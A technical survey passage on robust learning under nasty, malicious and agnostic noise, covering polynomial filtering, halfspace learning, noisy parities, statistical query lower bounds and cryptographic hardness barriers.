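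A suitable threshold always exists in the third step. The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral, over all thresholds, of the fraction of values above it. If no threshold were suitable, the polynomial's average over the data would be at most 2 · ε/4 + ε/2 = ε, and the algorithm would already have stopped. Clean examples exceed the threshold about as often as reference inputs do, so at least half of the deleted examples come from the adversary.

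The regression afterwards needs a polynomial p that is close to the target f on the remaining data, including the planted inputs that survived. The filter can't test this directly, since the learner doesn't know f and |f(x) − p(x)| is not a polynomial. The proof therefore uses sandwiching polynomials, a pair of low-degree polynomials with

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x)

on every input and a small average gap on uniform inputs. The gap p_up − p_down is itself a non-negative polynomial of low degree, so it stays small on average after filtering, although the learner never finds out which polynomial it is. Since the gap is at least |f(x) − p_down(x)| everywhere, p_down is close to the target on the filtered data as well.

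That such polynomials exist for circuits follows from a 2008 theorem by Mark Braverman in the theory of pseudorandomness. He proved that constant-depth circuits cannot distinguish uniform inputs from inputs on which every small group of bits looks uniform. Sandwiching polynomials explain why, because the average of a degree-k polynomial depends on only k bits at a time. For circuits of size s and depth ℓ, the required degree is

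k = (log s)^(O(ℓ)) · log(1/ε),

and the learner runs in time d^(O(k)). Its running time is therefore quasipolynomial for circuits of polynomial size, as it was for Linial, Mansour and Nisan without noise.

The error bound of 2η + ε comes from counting the hypothesis's possible errors. Suppose the adversary has replaced 50 of 1,000 examples and the filter deletes 20 of the false ones. The filter also deletes at most 20 clean examples, and it leaves 30 false ones. The target disagrees with at most these 30, so the fitted hypothesis disagrees with at most about 30 of the remaining examples. In the worst case, the examples it disagrees with are all clean, and it is also wrong on the 20 clean examples that the filter deleted and the 50 that the adversary removed. That makes 100 errors on the original 1,000 examples, an error rate of 2η.

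### Ordinary approximations are enough

Sandwiching is a stronger requirement than closeness on average, and for some classes it needs polynomials of much higher degree. An intersection of k linear threshold functions labels an input +1 when all k of them do. Under label noise, regression learns such intersections in time whose exponent grows like log k. Before 2025, the best algorithm of this kind for nasty noise used sandwiching polynomials, had an exponent that grew like k⁶, and guaranteed an error no better than 4η + ε. No non-trivial result was then known for monotone functions, where changing a bit from −1 to +1 never changes the label from +1 to −1.

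Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) closed most of this gap in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*. They proved that a class can be learned with error 2η + ε under nasty noise if it has ordinary low-degree approximations. The result was surprising because theorists had widely believed that such approximations protect only against flipped labels.

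Their proof applies the filter to a different polynomial. If p* approximates a function whose values are all −1 or +1, then p*(x)² is close to 1 on most clean inputs, so the polynomial p*(x)² − 1 is small on average. The filter keeps its average small on the remaining data. Suppose that K planted examples survive. The average of p*² over them is then at most about 1, except for an amount that the proof absorbs into ε, and so is the average of |p*|. The total distance between their labels and p* is therefore at most

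K + K = 2K,

which is the most that K flipped labels could have added. After filtering, a planted example does no more harm to the regression than a flipped label, and the count of errors from the circuit proof again gives 2η + ε.

Since p*(x)² − 1 can be negative, the filter must handle polynomials of either sign, whereas the circuit learner's filter handles only non-negative ones. The filter would also delete too many clean inputs unless low-degree polynomials rarely took large values on them. Hypercontractivity ensures that large values are rare by bounding a polynomial's higher moments in terms of its average absolute value. Uniform bits, Gaussian inputs and many other distributions satisfy this condition.

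Handling planted inputs makes the algorithm slower. Regression under label noise needs an average squared approximation error of about ε², but making p*² − 1 small enough requires an error of about ε⁴. For intersections of k linear threshold functions, this raises the running time from d^(Õ(log(k)/ε⁴)) to d^(Õ(log(k)/ε⁸)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. Both are polynomial in d when k and ε are fixed. But at ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁸ is 100 million, so the algorithm is only of theoretical interest. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) has since reduced the exponent to Õ(log(k)/ε²) and lowered the error to η + ε.

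Sandwiching polynomials remain useful when the adversary adds more data than regression alone could tolerate. The 2025 filtering paper also considers an adversary that removes nothing but may add as many examples as there are clean ones, or even several times as many. For example, if it adds 1,000 examples to 1,000 clean ones, it might label 900 of them correctly but choose their inputs to mislead the regression, and give the other 100 false labels. The target disagrees with only those 100. For a class with low-degree sandwiching polynomials, the learner's error is therefore at most 100/1,000 + ε, or 10% plus ε, and the 900 misleading inputs don't increase this bound. For constant-depth circuits, the learner runs in quasipolynomial time. For monotone functions, which have approximating polynomials of moderate degree but no comparable sandwiching ones, any learner with this guarantee needs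 exponentially many examples.

### Linear threshold functions on the sphere

For linear threshold functions (halfspaces), researchers have tried to remove 1/ε from the exponent as well, so that the running time is polynomial in both the dimension d and 1/ε. They first succeeded with continuous inputs. In the standard case, inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is sign(w*·x), whose boundary passes through the centre. Results are usually compared by the highest malicious noise rate at which an algorithm can still reach error ε. No algorithm can tolerate a rate above ε/(1 + ε), and the general method of Kearns and Li tolerates a rate on the order of ε/d.

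A simple algorithm estimates w* by averaging the vectors y·x over all examples. On clean data, the average points in the direction of w*, but its length is only about 0.8/√d because the inputs point in nearly all directions and mostly cancel. The adversary can plant unit vectors that all point the same way, which shifts the average by η. To keep the error below ε, the algorithm can only tolerate a noise rate η on the order of ε/√d. In 1,000 dimensions with ε = 0.05, that is about 0.4%.

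Later algorithms limit how well the adversary can coordinate its examples. Kalai and colleagues observed that uniform points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost at right angles, so the learner can delete pairs that lie suspiciously close together. The adversary's remaining examples have small inner products, and their average has length at most about 1/d^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The total shift is therefore at most about η/d^(1/4). It must stay below about ε/√d, so the algorithm tolerates a noise rate η of about ε/d^(1/4).

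Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, replaced the test on pairs with principal component analysis, which finds the direction w along which the data vary most. On clean data, (w·x)² averages about 1/d in every direction. If the average in some direction exceeds this by more than a logarithmic factor, the algorithm deletes the examples with the largest values of (w·x)² and looks again. Afterwards, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the planted examples can shift the average by at most about √(η·log(d/ε)/d). The factor 1/√d now appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving a tolerated rate on the order of

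ε²/log(d/ε).

The dependence on d is exponentially better, but the bound now contains ε² instead of ε. If we ignore constant factors, the new bound exceeds the earlier one at ε = 0.05 only when the dimension is above about two billion.

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) gives an algorithm that tolerates a noise rate of a constant times the target error ε, which is optimal up to that constant. The algorithm improves its hypothesis in stages, each of which reduces the error by a constant factor. If the current hypothesis is fairly accurate, any better one nearby disagrees with it almost only on inputs close to its boundary, so the algorithm uses only examples in a narrow band around that boundary. Finding a hypothesis with a constant error rate within the band, say 10%, is enough to reduce the error on the whole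 sphere.

As the band narrows, corrupted examples can make up a larger share of the data inside it. Suppose η is 0.5% and the band contains 10% of clean inputs. Even if the adversary puts all its examples in the band, they make up only about 5% of the data there. In a later stage, when the band contains 2% of clean inputs, they can make up about 20%. The last band contains a share of inputs proportional to ε, so the noise inside it stays below a fixed constant whenever η is below a suitable constant times ε.

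In each stage, the algorithm first gives suspicious examples a lower weight, so that the data don't vary too much in any relevant direction. It then minimises the hinge loss

max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ),

which is zero for examples on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least τ and grows steadily for all others. Unlike the number of errors, this loss is convex and therefore easy to minimise. The margin τ shrinks along with the band. Without the bands, an adversary could place all its examples directly opposite w*, and minimising the hinge loss would tolerate a rate of only about ε²/√d.

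The same method works for all isotropic log-concave distributions, a family that includes the standard Gaussian. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) proved that the method needs only on the order of d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also extended the method to nasty noise, if the learner can collect a new corrupted sample for each stage.

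### Linear threshold functions on bits

Localisation does not carry over to uniform bits. On the sphere, halving the width of a narrow band roughly halves the fraction of inputs it contains. This can fail on bits. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is always at least 1 away from zero, so a narrow band around its boundary is empty, while x₁ + x₂ is exactly zero on half of all inputs.

Under label noise, regression learns linear threshold functions over d uniformly random bits in time d^(Õ(1/ε²)). In 2008, O'Donnell and Servedio removed 1/ε from the exponent of d, but their running time included a factor exponential in a power of 1/ε. A 2014 algorithm reduced this factor to 2^(O(log³(1/ε))), but with a weaker error guarantee. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan presented the first algorithm whose running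 time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. It works under nasty noise and achieves error η^(1/c) + ε for some constant c, up to a constant factor.

To find the bits that matter most, the algorithm first estimates the average of y·xᵢ for each bit and keeps the k bits with the largest absolute averages, where k is about 1/ε⁸. In a linear threshold function, bits with larger weights also have larger averages. Noise can put some bits in the wrong order, but treating the chosen bits as the ones with the largest weights changes the target on at most about a 4ηk fraction of inputs.

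The critical index lemma, a structural result, then gives two cases. In the sparse case, the function is very close to one that depends only on the k chosen bits. In the structured case, a few of the chosen bits have large weights, and the remaining weights are all small and roughly comparable in size. The algorithm isn't given the case or the number of large weights, so it tries every possibility and keeps the hypothesis that fits fresh data best.

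The sparse case involves only k dimensions. The learner needs a number of examples that depends on ε but not on d, so at a low enough noise rate the sample probably contains no false labels. Linear programming then finds a threshold function that agrees with every example. Enumerating all threshold functions on k bits would take time exponential in k, and therefore in 1/ε.

In the structured case, the many small weights can be treated as random noise, because their combined contribution is close to a Gaussian by the Berry–Esseen theorem, a quantitative version of the central limit theorem. Given the bits with large weights, the probability of the label +1 is then a smooth, S-shaped function of their weighted sum, which statisticians call a generalised linear model. Earlier algorithms could fit such models, but their running time grew polynomially with the size of the weights, which can be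 as large as 2^(O(d log d)) for threshold functions on bits. The new algorithm minimises a convex loss with the ellipsoid method, whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the weights, so it stays polynomial in d. The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

With the large weights fixed, the learner finds the small ones by minimising a hinge loss. This works because, as on the sphere, the Gaussian-like sum of the small terms rarely falls very close to the boundary. Under nasty noise, the learner first removes outliers so that planted inputs can't dominate the loss.

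The algorithm avoids noise in its small samples instead of correcting for it. The size of these samples depends only on ε, so the tolerated noise rate does not shrink as d grows. (A nasty adversary could target the small samples if it knew which examples they would contain. The learner prevents this by working on a random part of a larger data set, as described earlier.)

However, the tolerated noise rate is tiny. Fitting the large weights takes about k² examples, and each contradicts the modified target with probability about kη. For all of them to be consistent with it, k³η must be well below 1. With k around 1/ε⁸, this requires η to be below about ε²⁴, and the proof uses ε²⁵ to absorb logarithmic factors. Under label noise, the error is on the order of η^(1/25) + ε. At η = 0.05, η^(1/25) is 89%, so the bound is worse than guessing. Even without the constant factor, the bound falls below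 50% only when fewer than about three labels in 100 million are false. Chandrasekaran and his co-authors note that the exponent could probably be improved, and they leave it unspecified for nasty noise.

### Accuracy against running time

At realistic noise rates, only the slower algorithms currently guarantee good accuracy on uniform bits. The table lists the main guarantees.

Intersections of two halfspaces include single halfspaces. A polynomial threshold function of degree k labels an input by the sign of a degree-k polynomial. For monotone functions, the running time is exponential in roughly √d, which is far below 2^d for long inputs but still not efficient.

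| Class | Inputs | Noise | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits of size s and depth ℓ | Uniform bits | Nasty | 2η + ε | d^(O(log s)^(ℓ−1) · log(1/ε)) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces (k ≥ 2) | Uniform bits or Gaussian | Nasty | 2η + ε | d^(Õ(log(k)/ε⁸)) |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree k | Gaussian | Nasty | 2η + ε | d^(Õ(k²/ε⁸)) |
| Monotone functions | Uniform bits | Nasty | 2η + ε | d^(Õ(√d/ε⁸)) |
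| Halfspaces | Uniform bits | Nasty | O(η^(1/c)) + ε, for a constant c | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Halfspaces through the centre | Uniform on the sphere | Malicious | O(η) + ε | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |

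## What keeps running times high for natural classes?

Parity functions are the clearest example of how noise can make an easy class hard to learn. They also help explain the running times for other classes, because a faster learner for halfspaces would speed up learning noisy parities.

### Parities with false labels

Let S be the unknown set of bits whose product is the target parity. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, each clean example becomes a linear equation modulo 2 in d unknowns, which indicate which bits are in S. Slightly more than d random equations almost always determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination finds it in polynomial time.

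With 5% random label noise, about one equation in twenty is false. The learner could pick d equations at random, solve them, test the result on fresh examples, and try again if it fails. For 40 bits, all 40 equations are true about 13% of the time, so a few dozen attempts are enough. For 1,000 bits, the chance is about 5 × 10^(−23). Elimination on the full data also fails, because a sum of m equations is true with probability ½ + ½(0.9)^m. For 100 equations, this exceeds ½ by only about 1/75,000.

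Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a way to eliminate unknowns with far fewer additions. Their algorithm divides the d bits into blocks and collects so many examples that many of them agree on the whole first block. Adding two such examples cancels the block in one step. After the algorithm has done the same for the other blocks, it has equations with a single unknown. If the number of blocks is about half of log₂ d, each final equation combines only about √d of the original examples, which leaves enough signal for a majority vote. The cost is the number of examples needed to find so many matches. Both the sample size and the running time are

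2^(O(d/log d)),

which is only slightly better than exponential. (For 1,000 bits and 5% noise, retrying Gaussian elimination is still faster.)

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) still gives this as the best known time bound. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) describes a variant by Lyubashevsky that needs only slightly more than d examples but takes time 2^(O(d/log log d)). If the learner knows that S contains only k bits, it can try all of the roughly d^k sets of that size. An algorithm by Gregory Valiant reduces the running time to about d^(0.8k), according to *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015).

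### From adversarial to random flips

An adversary that chooses which labels to flip can do more than hide the target. It can also make other parities fit the data fairly well. Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved in 2006 that, on uniform inputs, this helps the adversary little. They gave a method for turning a learner for random label noise into one for agnostic noise:

1. Draw m random strings of d signs, which we can call masks.
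2. For each example and each mask, toss a coin. On heads, multiply the input by the mask, bit by bit, and flip the label.
3. Run the learner for random noise on the new examples and test its answer on fresh data.

Multiplying an input by a mask either flips the value of a given parity or leaves it unchanged. If every mask flips the parity, the parity and the label always change together, so their correlation is preserved. If some mask leaves the parity unchanged, the coin toss for that mask flips the label half the time without changing the parity, so the correlation disappears.

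Each parity survives with probability 2^(−m). In the rare attempts where the target survives, almost all of the adversary's other patterns are gone, and the remaining false labels look random. A learner that runs in time T uses at most T examples, so it can't distinguish these labels from truly random ones if 2^m is well above T². The method therefore takes about T² attempts, each taking time T. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) reports this total of T³ for the reduction. Cubing 2^(O(d/log d)) changes only the constant in the exponent, so the time bound of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman also holds for agnostic noise.

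Noise with a known structure can be much easier to handle. Suppose examples come in groups of three, with at most one false label in each group. Then at least one of any two equations in a group is true, which the learner can write as a quadratic equation that always holds. Treating each product of two unknowns as a new unknown makes the system linear again, though 40 unknown bits become 820 unknowns. Arora and Ge used this idea to give polynomial-time algorithms for structured noise. With independent noise at a constant rate, no such guarantee holds for any small group of examples.

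### What the learner could do with queries

If the learner could choose its inputs, parities would be easy again. Suppose that an adversary has fixed false labels on 5% of all inputs, and the learner can query the label of any input. To test whether bit i belongs to S, it queries a random input and the same input with bit i flipped. If both labels are true, they differ exactly when bit i belongs to S. Both are true for at least 90% of inputs, so a majority vote over a few dozen pairs determines whether the bit belongs to S.

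At noise rates of ¼ or more, one of the two labels in a comparison may be false at least half the time. Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm avoids this by using only one noisy label per comparison. The learner draws t random inputs and tries all 2^t combinations of the target's values on them. The parity of a bitwise product of inputs is the product of their parities, so the correct guess gives the target's values on all 2^t − 1 products of these inputs. For each product, the learner flips bit i, asks for the label of the result, and compares that label with the value it already has for the product. The products are pairwise independent, which is enough for a majority vote to work. Since t grows logarithmically, the number of guesses is polynomial.

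The Goldreich-Levin algorithm returns a short list of all parities that fit the labels noticeably better than chance. In coding terms, it list-decodes the parity code while reading only a polynomial number of the 2^d positions.

Random examples almost never contain the pairs this method needs. Among 1,000 random 40-bit inputs, the chance that some pair differs in exactly one bit is about one in 55,000, and it falls quickly as inputs get longer. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm must build its simple equations by combining random examples, which is why it needs so many.

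Queries also help with halfspaces. Neeman (2026), in *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces*, gives a query algorithm that finds a halfspace within ε of the best fit in time

poly(d) + 2^(poly(1/ε)).

The exponent of d no longer depends on ε, as it does for polynomial regression on random examples.

### What a learner can find out from averages

Researchers can prove lower bounds for a large family of learners using Kearns's statistical query model, in which the learner sees only estimated averages. Each query's answer is accurate to within a tolerance τ, and about 1/τ² random examples are enough to estimate it. A learner is efficient in this model if it makes polynomially many queries and its tolerance is at least 1 over a polynomial in d.

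Such a learner cannot find a parity, even without noise. It already knows the input distribution, so a query gives it new information only through the correlation between some function g and the labels. If the values of g lie between −1 and 1, Parseval's identity implies that g has a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. For all other parities, an answer of zero is within the tolerance τ. With τ = 0.001, each query rules out at most a million parities. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 parities on 128 bits, so the learner needs more than 10^32 queries.

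This bound doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination because it uses exact relations between individual examples, which "averages can miss" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A small amount of noise makes these relations unreliable but doesn't remove the advantage entirely. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm learns parities on the first log d · log log d bits in polynomial time despite a constant rate of random noise, whereas statistical query learners need a superpolynomial number of queries. Lower bounds in this model therefore apply only to statistical query algorithms, and other algorithms can sometimes beat them.

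### Approximation degree sets the price of agnostic learning

The usual goal in agnostic learning is a hypothesis whose error rate on the noisy labels is at most ε above that of the best concept in the class. L1 regression finds one in time d^(O(ℓ)). Here ℓ, the L1 approximation degree, is the lowest degree at which every concept in the class has a polynomial within about ε of it in average absolute difference.

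Dachman-Soled, Feldman, Tan, Wan and Wimmer (2015) proved that statistical query learners cannot do much better on uniform bits. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) proved the same for Gaussian inputs in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*. The lower bound in both cases is about d^(Ω(ℓ)).

The majority of three ±1 bits, ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), shows why. The polynomial ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) differs from it by ½ on every input, and no polynomial of degree at most 2 has a smaller average absolute error. This is because the function −x₁x₂x₃ has correlation ½ with the majority and zero correlation with every polynomial of degree at most 2. The difference between the majority and any such polynomial therefore has correlation ½ with −x₁x₂x₃. Since −x₁x₂x₃ is always ±1, the average absolute difference must be at least ½.

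If polynomials of degree below ℓ cannot come within ε of a concept, then by linear programming duality some function g with values between −1 and 1 has zero correlation with all of them and a correlation of at least ε with the concept. An agnostic adversary can draw random labels whose average at each input x is g(x). These labels correlate with the concept, but any statistic that involves fewer than ℓ input bits looks the same as it would if the labels were coin tosses.

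The learner must also find which bits the concept uses. Among 1,000 bits there are about 166 million sets of three, and each query can rule out only a few. On Gaussian inputs, the adversary instead hides the concept in an unknown direction.

For halfspaces, the necessary exponent is on the order of 1/ε². The majority of k bits, with k odd, agrees with the parity of the same bits, or with its negation, on a fraction

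½ + 1/√(2πk)

of inputs, approximately. For k = 101 this is 54%. A learner with ε below 4% must do better than guessing on labels that follow this parity, so it has to discover something about a set of 101 unknown bits. In general, k can be as large as about 1/(2πε²). Regression needs a degree of Õ(1/ε²), which matches this up to logarithmic factors.

The lower bound for Gaussian inputs is d^(Ω(1/ε²)). *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) studies an easier version of the problem, in which the learner competes only with halfspaces whose inputs have received a small random perturbation. It proves that for statistical query algorithms the exponent of d must still grow at least like log(1/ε), so their complexity is not polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

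For monotone functions, the exponent is about √d. Dachman-Soled et al. showed that some monotone functions are very close to functions uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree up to roughly √d. Regression needs an exponent of Õ(√d/ε), so for a fixed ε the two bounds again agree up to logarithmic factors.

Researchers have also narrowed the gap for other classes on Gaussian inputs. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2022) raised the lower bound for intersections of k halfspaces to an exponent of about log k, which matches regression when ε is fixed. In *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026) improved the upper bounds by reducing the polynomial degree from the order of Γ²/ε⁴ to Õ(Γ²/ε²), where Γ is the size of the boundary between the two labels, weighted by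 the Gaussian density. This makes regression nearly optimal for polynomial threshold functions in the statistical query model.

### Halfspaces and noisy parities

The connection between majorities and parities also gives a reason to doubt that other kinds of algorithms could learn halfspaces much faster. Suppose we give an efficient agnostic learner for halfspaces examples labeled by a noisy parity over the bits in S. If ε is small enough, its hypothesis must predict the labels slightly better than chance. We can then find the bits in S one at a time by replacing a bit with a coin toss in every example, which makes the labels unpredictable if the bit belongs to S and leaves them as predictable as before if it doesn't.

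For a parity on up to d bits, ε has to be around 1/√d. An exponent of order 1/ε² then gives no improvement over trying every parity. But *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* recalls that reducing the exponent to 1/ε^(2−β), for any constant β > 0, would give a faster algorithm for noisy parities, with an exponent of about d^(1−β/2), far below d/log d for large d.

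That argument measures error against the noisy labels. The obstacle remains when we measure error against the true target, as the following calculation, which is not in these papers, shows. The labels −x₁x₂x₃ agree on 75% of inputs with the majority of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and also with each of the three functions that negate two of the bits before taking the majority. Any of these four halfspaces could therefore be the target at a noise rate of 25%. The average of the four functions is −½x₁x₂x₃ at every input, so a hypothesis that has no correlation with this parity has an average error of 50% over the four targets. The lowest possible average error is 25%, and only the hypothesis −x₁x₂x₃ achieves it.

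The same argument works for 101 bits, where the noise rate is 46%. The adversary needs less noise if the halfspace answers −1 unless three additional bits are all +1, which confines the difficult part to an eighth of all inputs and lowers the noise rate to about 5.8%. A learner that guarantees error η + ε at that rate, with ε well below 0.5%, has to predict the hidden parity better than chance.

The polynomial-time halfspace algorithm avoids this obstacle by accepting a larger error than η + ε.

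### Circuits that compute pseudorandom functions

Constant-depth circuits are hard to learn even without noise. Kharitonov proved in 1993 that, if factoring is hard enough, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn them on uniform inputs, even with queries.

The idea is to use a pseudorandom function on only a few of the input bits. The low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan shows that a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size cannot compute such a function on all d bits. But it can compute any sufficiently shallow function on m = (log d)^c bits, for a constant c, if the circuit's depth is large enough compared with c. For example, when d is a million and c = 3, m is about 8,000.

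If breaking the pseudorandom function takes time 2^(m^γ) for some γ > 0, then learning the circuit takes about

2^((log d)^(cγ)).

This grows faster than any polynomial in d whenever cγ exceeds 1, and deeper circuits allow a larger c. Under this assumption, the quasipolynomial running time of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, which Klivans and colleagues match under nasty noise, is therefore close to the best possible.

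### Corrupting the inputs as well

The lower bounds for agnostic learning involve an adversary that changes only labels. In 2026, Klivans and colleagues proved that letting it change inputs too cannot make the problem dramatically harder, if the clean inputs are Gaussian or uniform bits. Suppose a class has L1 approximation degree ℓ, for an approximation error of a small constant times ε. Their algorithm then reaches error η + ε under nasty noise in time polynomial in d^(ℓ′), 1/ε and a logarithmic factor for the failure probability, where

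ℓ′ = O(ℓ²/ε⁴).

The proof converts an L1 approximation into one with a small average squared error. If a polynomial q of degree ℓ is close to the target on average, its sign rarely disagrees with the target. The proof can therefore treat sign(q) as the target and count the few disagreements as additional corruption. The function sign(q) is a polynomial threshold function of degree ℓ, and every such function has an approximating polynomial of degree O(ℓ²/β²) with average squared error β. The algorithm needs β to be on the order of ε², which gives the degree ℓ²/ε⁴.

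Kane proved the required approximation theorem for Gaussian inputs in 2011. The version for uniform bits comes from OpenAI's 2026 work on the Gotsman–Linial conjecture, which concerns how often a polynomial threshold function changes value when one bit flips. Klivans and colleagues credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with suggesting the step from L1 to squared error.

The algorithm updates a polynomial in rounds rather than fitting a single one to the data. In each round, it can estimate, for any candidate target, the error the current hypothesis would have if that candidate were the true target, and how much corruption would then be needed to explain the data. It moves the polynomial towards candidates for which the estimated error exceeds the estimated corruption. It also filters the data again in every round, using weights that depend on the current polynomial. The final hypothesis picks a random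 round and uses the sign of that round's polynomial. Averaged over the rounds, its error exceeds the estimated corruption for the true target by at most a small amount, and that estimate is at most about η.

The general bound can be much larger than necessary. For halfspaces, ℓ is about 1/ε², so ℓ²/ε⁴ is about 1/ε⁸. At ε = 0.1, this raises the exponent in the running time from about 100 to about 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For monotone functions, the bound is about d/ε⁶, which is useless because every function on d bits is a polynomial of degree at most d. Klivans and colleagues give a second argument for classes whose labels rarely change when a few random bits flip. It lowers the exponents to Õ(1/ε²) for halfspaces and Õ(√d/ε) for monotone functions, nearly the same as without corrupted inputs.

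The general theorem still implies that if a class is efficiently agnostically learnable in the statistical query model for every fixed ε, it is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise for every fixed ε. Agnostic learning in that model has complexity at least about d^(Ω(ℓ)), so it can be efficient only if ℓ is bounded, which also bounds ℓ²/ε⁴ when ε is fixed.

### Why this does not contradict the separations

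The classes that separate malicious from nasty noise do not satisfy the theorem's condition. A statistical-query algorithm can learn the hidden-key class from clean data by querying the average label in each block, decoding the key and computing all the other labels. But label-only noise can erase the key, and then no efficient algorithm can do better than guessing on the value side. Low-degree polynomials therefore cannot approximate the class, since L1 regression would learn it agnostically if they could.

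The theorem also fits the earlier finding that a nasty adversary's advantage comes from choosing which examples to corrupt. An agnostic adversary can already choose where to put the false labels, so being able to write new inputs as well increases the exponent at most polynomially.

### Which barriers could fall

Some of these obstacles are more firmly established than others. The table lists the fastest known learners for uniform bits. The results for parities are for label noise, and those for the other classes are for nasty noise with a target error of η + ε.

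| Class | Running time | Main obstacle | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | 2^(O(d/log d)) | No faster way to solve noisy linear equations | Conjectured, and proved for statistical queries |
| Halfspaces | d^(Õ(1/ε²)) | Hidden parities | Proved for statistical queries, and conditional on noisy parities being hard for other algorithms |
| Monotone functions | d^(Õ(√d/ε)) | Too little information in the examples | Proved for all algorithms |
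| Constant-depth circuits | Quasipolynomial | Pseudorandom functions | Conditional on cryptographic assumptions |

The result for monotone functions is unconditional because it concerns the number of examples. On 100 bits, about 8% of inputs have exactly 50 bits set to +1. A function that answers +1 above this level and −1 below it is monotone whatever labels it gives to the roughly 10^29 inputs on the level. A learner can only guess the labels it hasn't seen, so without an astronomically large sample its error is about 4% even on clean data. Blum, Burch and Langford proved in 1998 that, for functions on d bits, no learner with polynomially many examples or queries can guarantee accuracy more than about (log d)/√d above 50%.

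A similar proof for halfspaces, parities or polynomial-size circuits is out of reach for now, because it would also prove that P does not equal NP. Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can reach error η + ε under nasty noise for any class of finite VC dimension, using on the order of 1/ε⁴ calls to an ERM oracle. If P equalled NP, an algorithm could perform ERM in polynomial time for all three classes, so this learner would run in polynomial time.

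Conditional barriers can fall when their assumptions are false. Many lower bounds in other areas relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT on n variables takes time exponential in n. In October 2026, Anthropic disproved it in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and OpenAI announced its own disproof. Neither result has had a practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The barriers in the table do not depend on this hypothesis.

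The barrier for circuits is more vulnerable to progress in cryptanalysis. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards. If factoring turned out to be easy, Kharitonov's original proof would no longer apply, and proving the barrier would require pseudorandom functions built from another hard problem.
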